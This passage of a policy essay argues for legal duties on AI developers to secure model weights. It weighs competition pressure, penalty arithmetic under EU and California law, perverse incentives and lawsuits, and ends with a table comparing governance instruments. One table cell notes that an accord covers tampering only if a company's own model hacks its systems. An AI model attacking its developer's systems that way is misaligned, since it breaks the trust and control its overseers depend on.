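Competition makes voluntary promises fragile. In February 2026, Anthropic cited competition when it declined to promise the level of security it recommends for the whole industry. A rule covering every leading American developer would largely remove that reason. It would not bind Chinese developers, but the best-known ones publish their weights, so they have much less to protect from theft.

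Pressure to move fast can also override warnings inside a company. Duball cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI executives pushed for faster model testing and that the company ignored staff concerns about security months before the attack on Hugging Face. A legal duty would have given those employees a stronger argument and perhaps a way to raise it outside the company.

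The other main argument is that most of the harm from a theft may fall on people who have no say in the company's security. Alex Pascal, who heads the Berkman Klein Center, an internet research centre at Harvard, told NPR that the public bears the consequences of the developers' race, and called for legal liability and regulation. The size of a penalty matters because the hypothetical control in the earlier example would cost the company $30 million a year more than it saved, although society as a whole would gain from it.

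California's maximum of $1 million would hardly persuade the company to adopt it unless the state found dozens of violations a year. Under the European Act, a company with a turnover of $20 billion could face a much larger fine:

3% × $20 billion = $600 million

If the company thought it had a 5% chance each year of receiving the maximum fine for lacking the control, its expected loss would be:

5% × $600 million = $30 million

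That would be just enough to make the control worth buying. But even a large fine has little effect if the company thinks nobody will find out. Regulators who never test a company's defences might therefore achieve less with a $600 million fine than regulators who inspect regularly could with a much smaller one.

Binding rules can also have bad effects. Companies may spend money on passing inspections when a skilled attacker would use a route the inspectors don't check. If a company expects a fine for every theft it reports, its managers may avoid looking for thefts. A sensible law would punish a company more heavily for concealing a theft or protecting its weights poorly than for being robbed, since even a well-defended company might lose its weights to a determined state.

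Lawsuits might partly substitute for regulation. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack, based partly on an existing California law against computer intrusion. Liability works less well for stolen weights. Someone harmed by a criminal's copy of a model would first have to discover where the copy came from, then prove that the developer's poor security was to blame. If a foreign government stole the weights, the victim might never trace the copy to its source.

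### The answers side by side

A dash means that the public accounts don't settle the point.

| Instrument | Mentions insiders? | Names attackers to stop? | Covers tampering? | Requires outside checks? | Penalty for companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Yes | No | No | No, companies explain their approach | None |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Only for models shared with the government | No | No | No, the government reviews the model if the company agrees | None |
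| Review framework, August 2026 | Reportedly limits and logs access during the review | — | — | Government review of the model, if the company agrees | None known |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Not in its four layers | No | Only if a company's own model hacks its systems | Yes, but of controls on models, not of weight security | None |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | — | — | — | "Where appropriate" | None |
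| Executive Order 14110, 2023 (revoked 2025) | No | Only "sophisticated threats" | Yes, during training | Reports to the government | Fine or prison for wilful refusal to report |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes | Yes, each company must name them | Yes | Yes, though companies may use equivalent measures | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53, in force | Yes | No | Yes | No, companies describe their approach | Up to $1 million per violation |
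| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes | No | Yes | No, companies describe their approach | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
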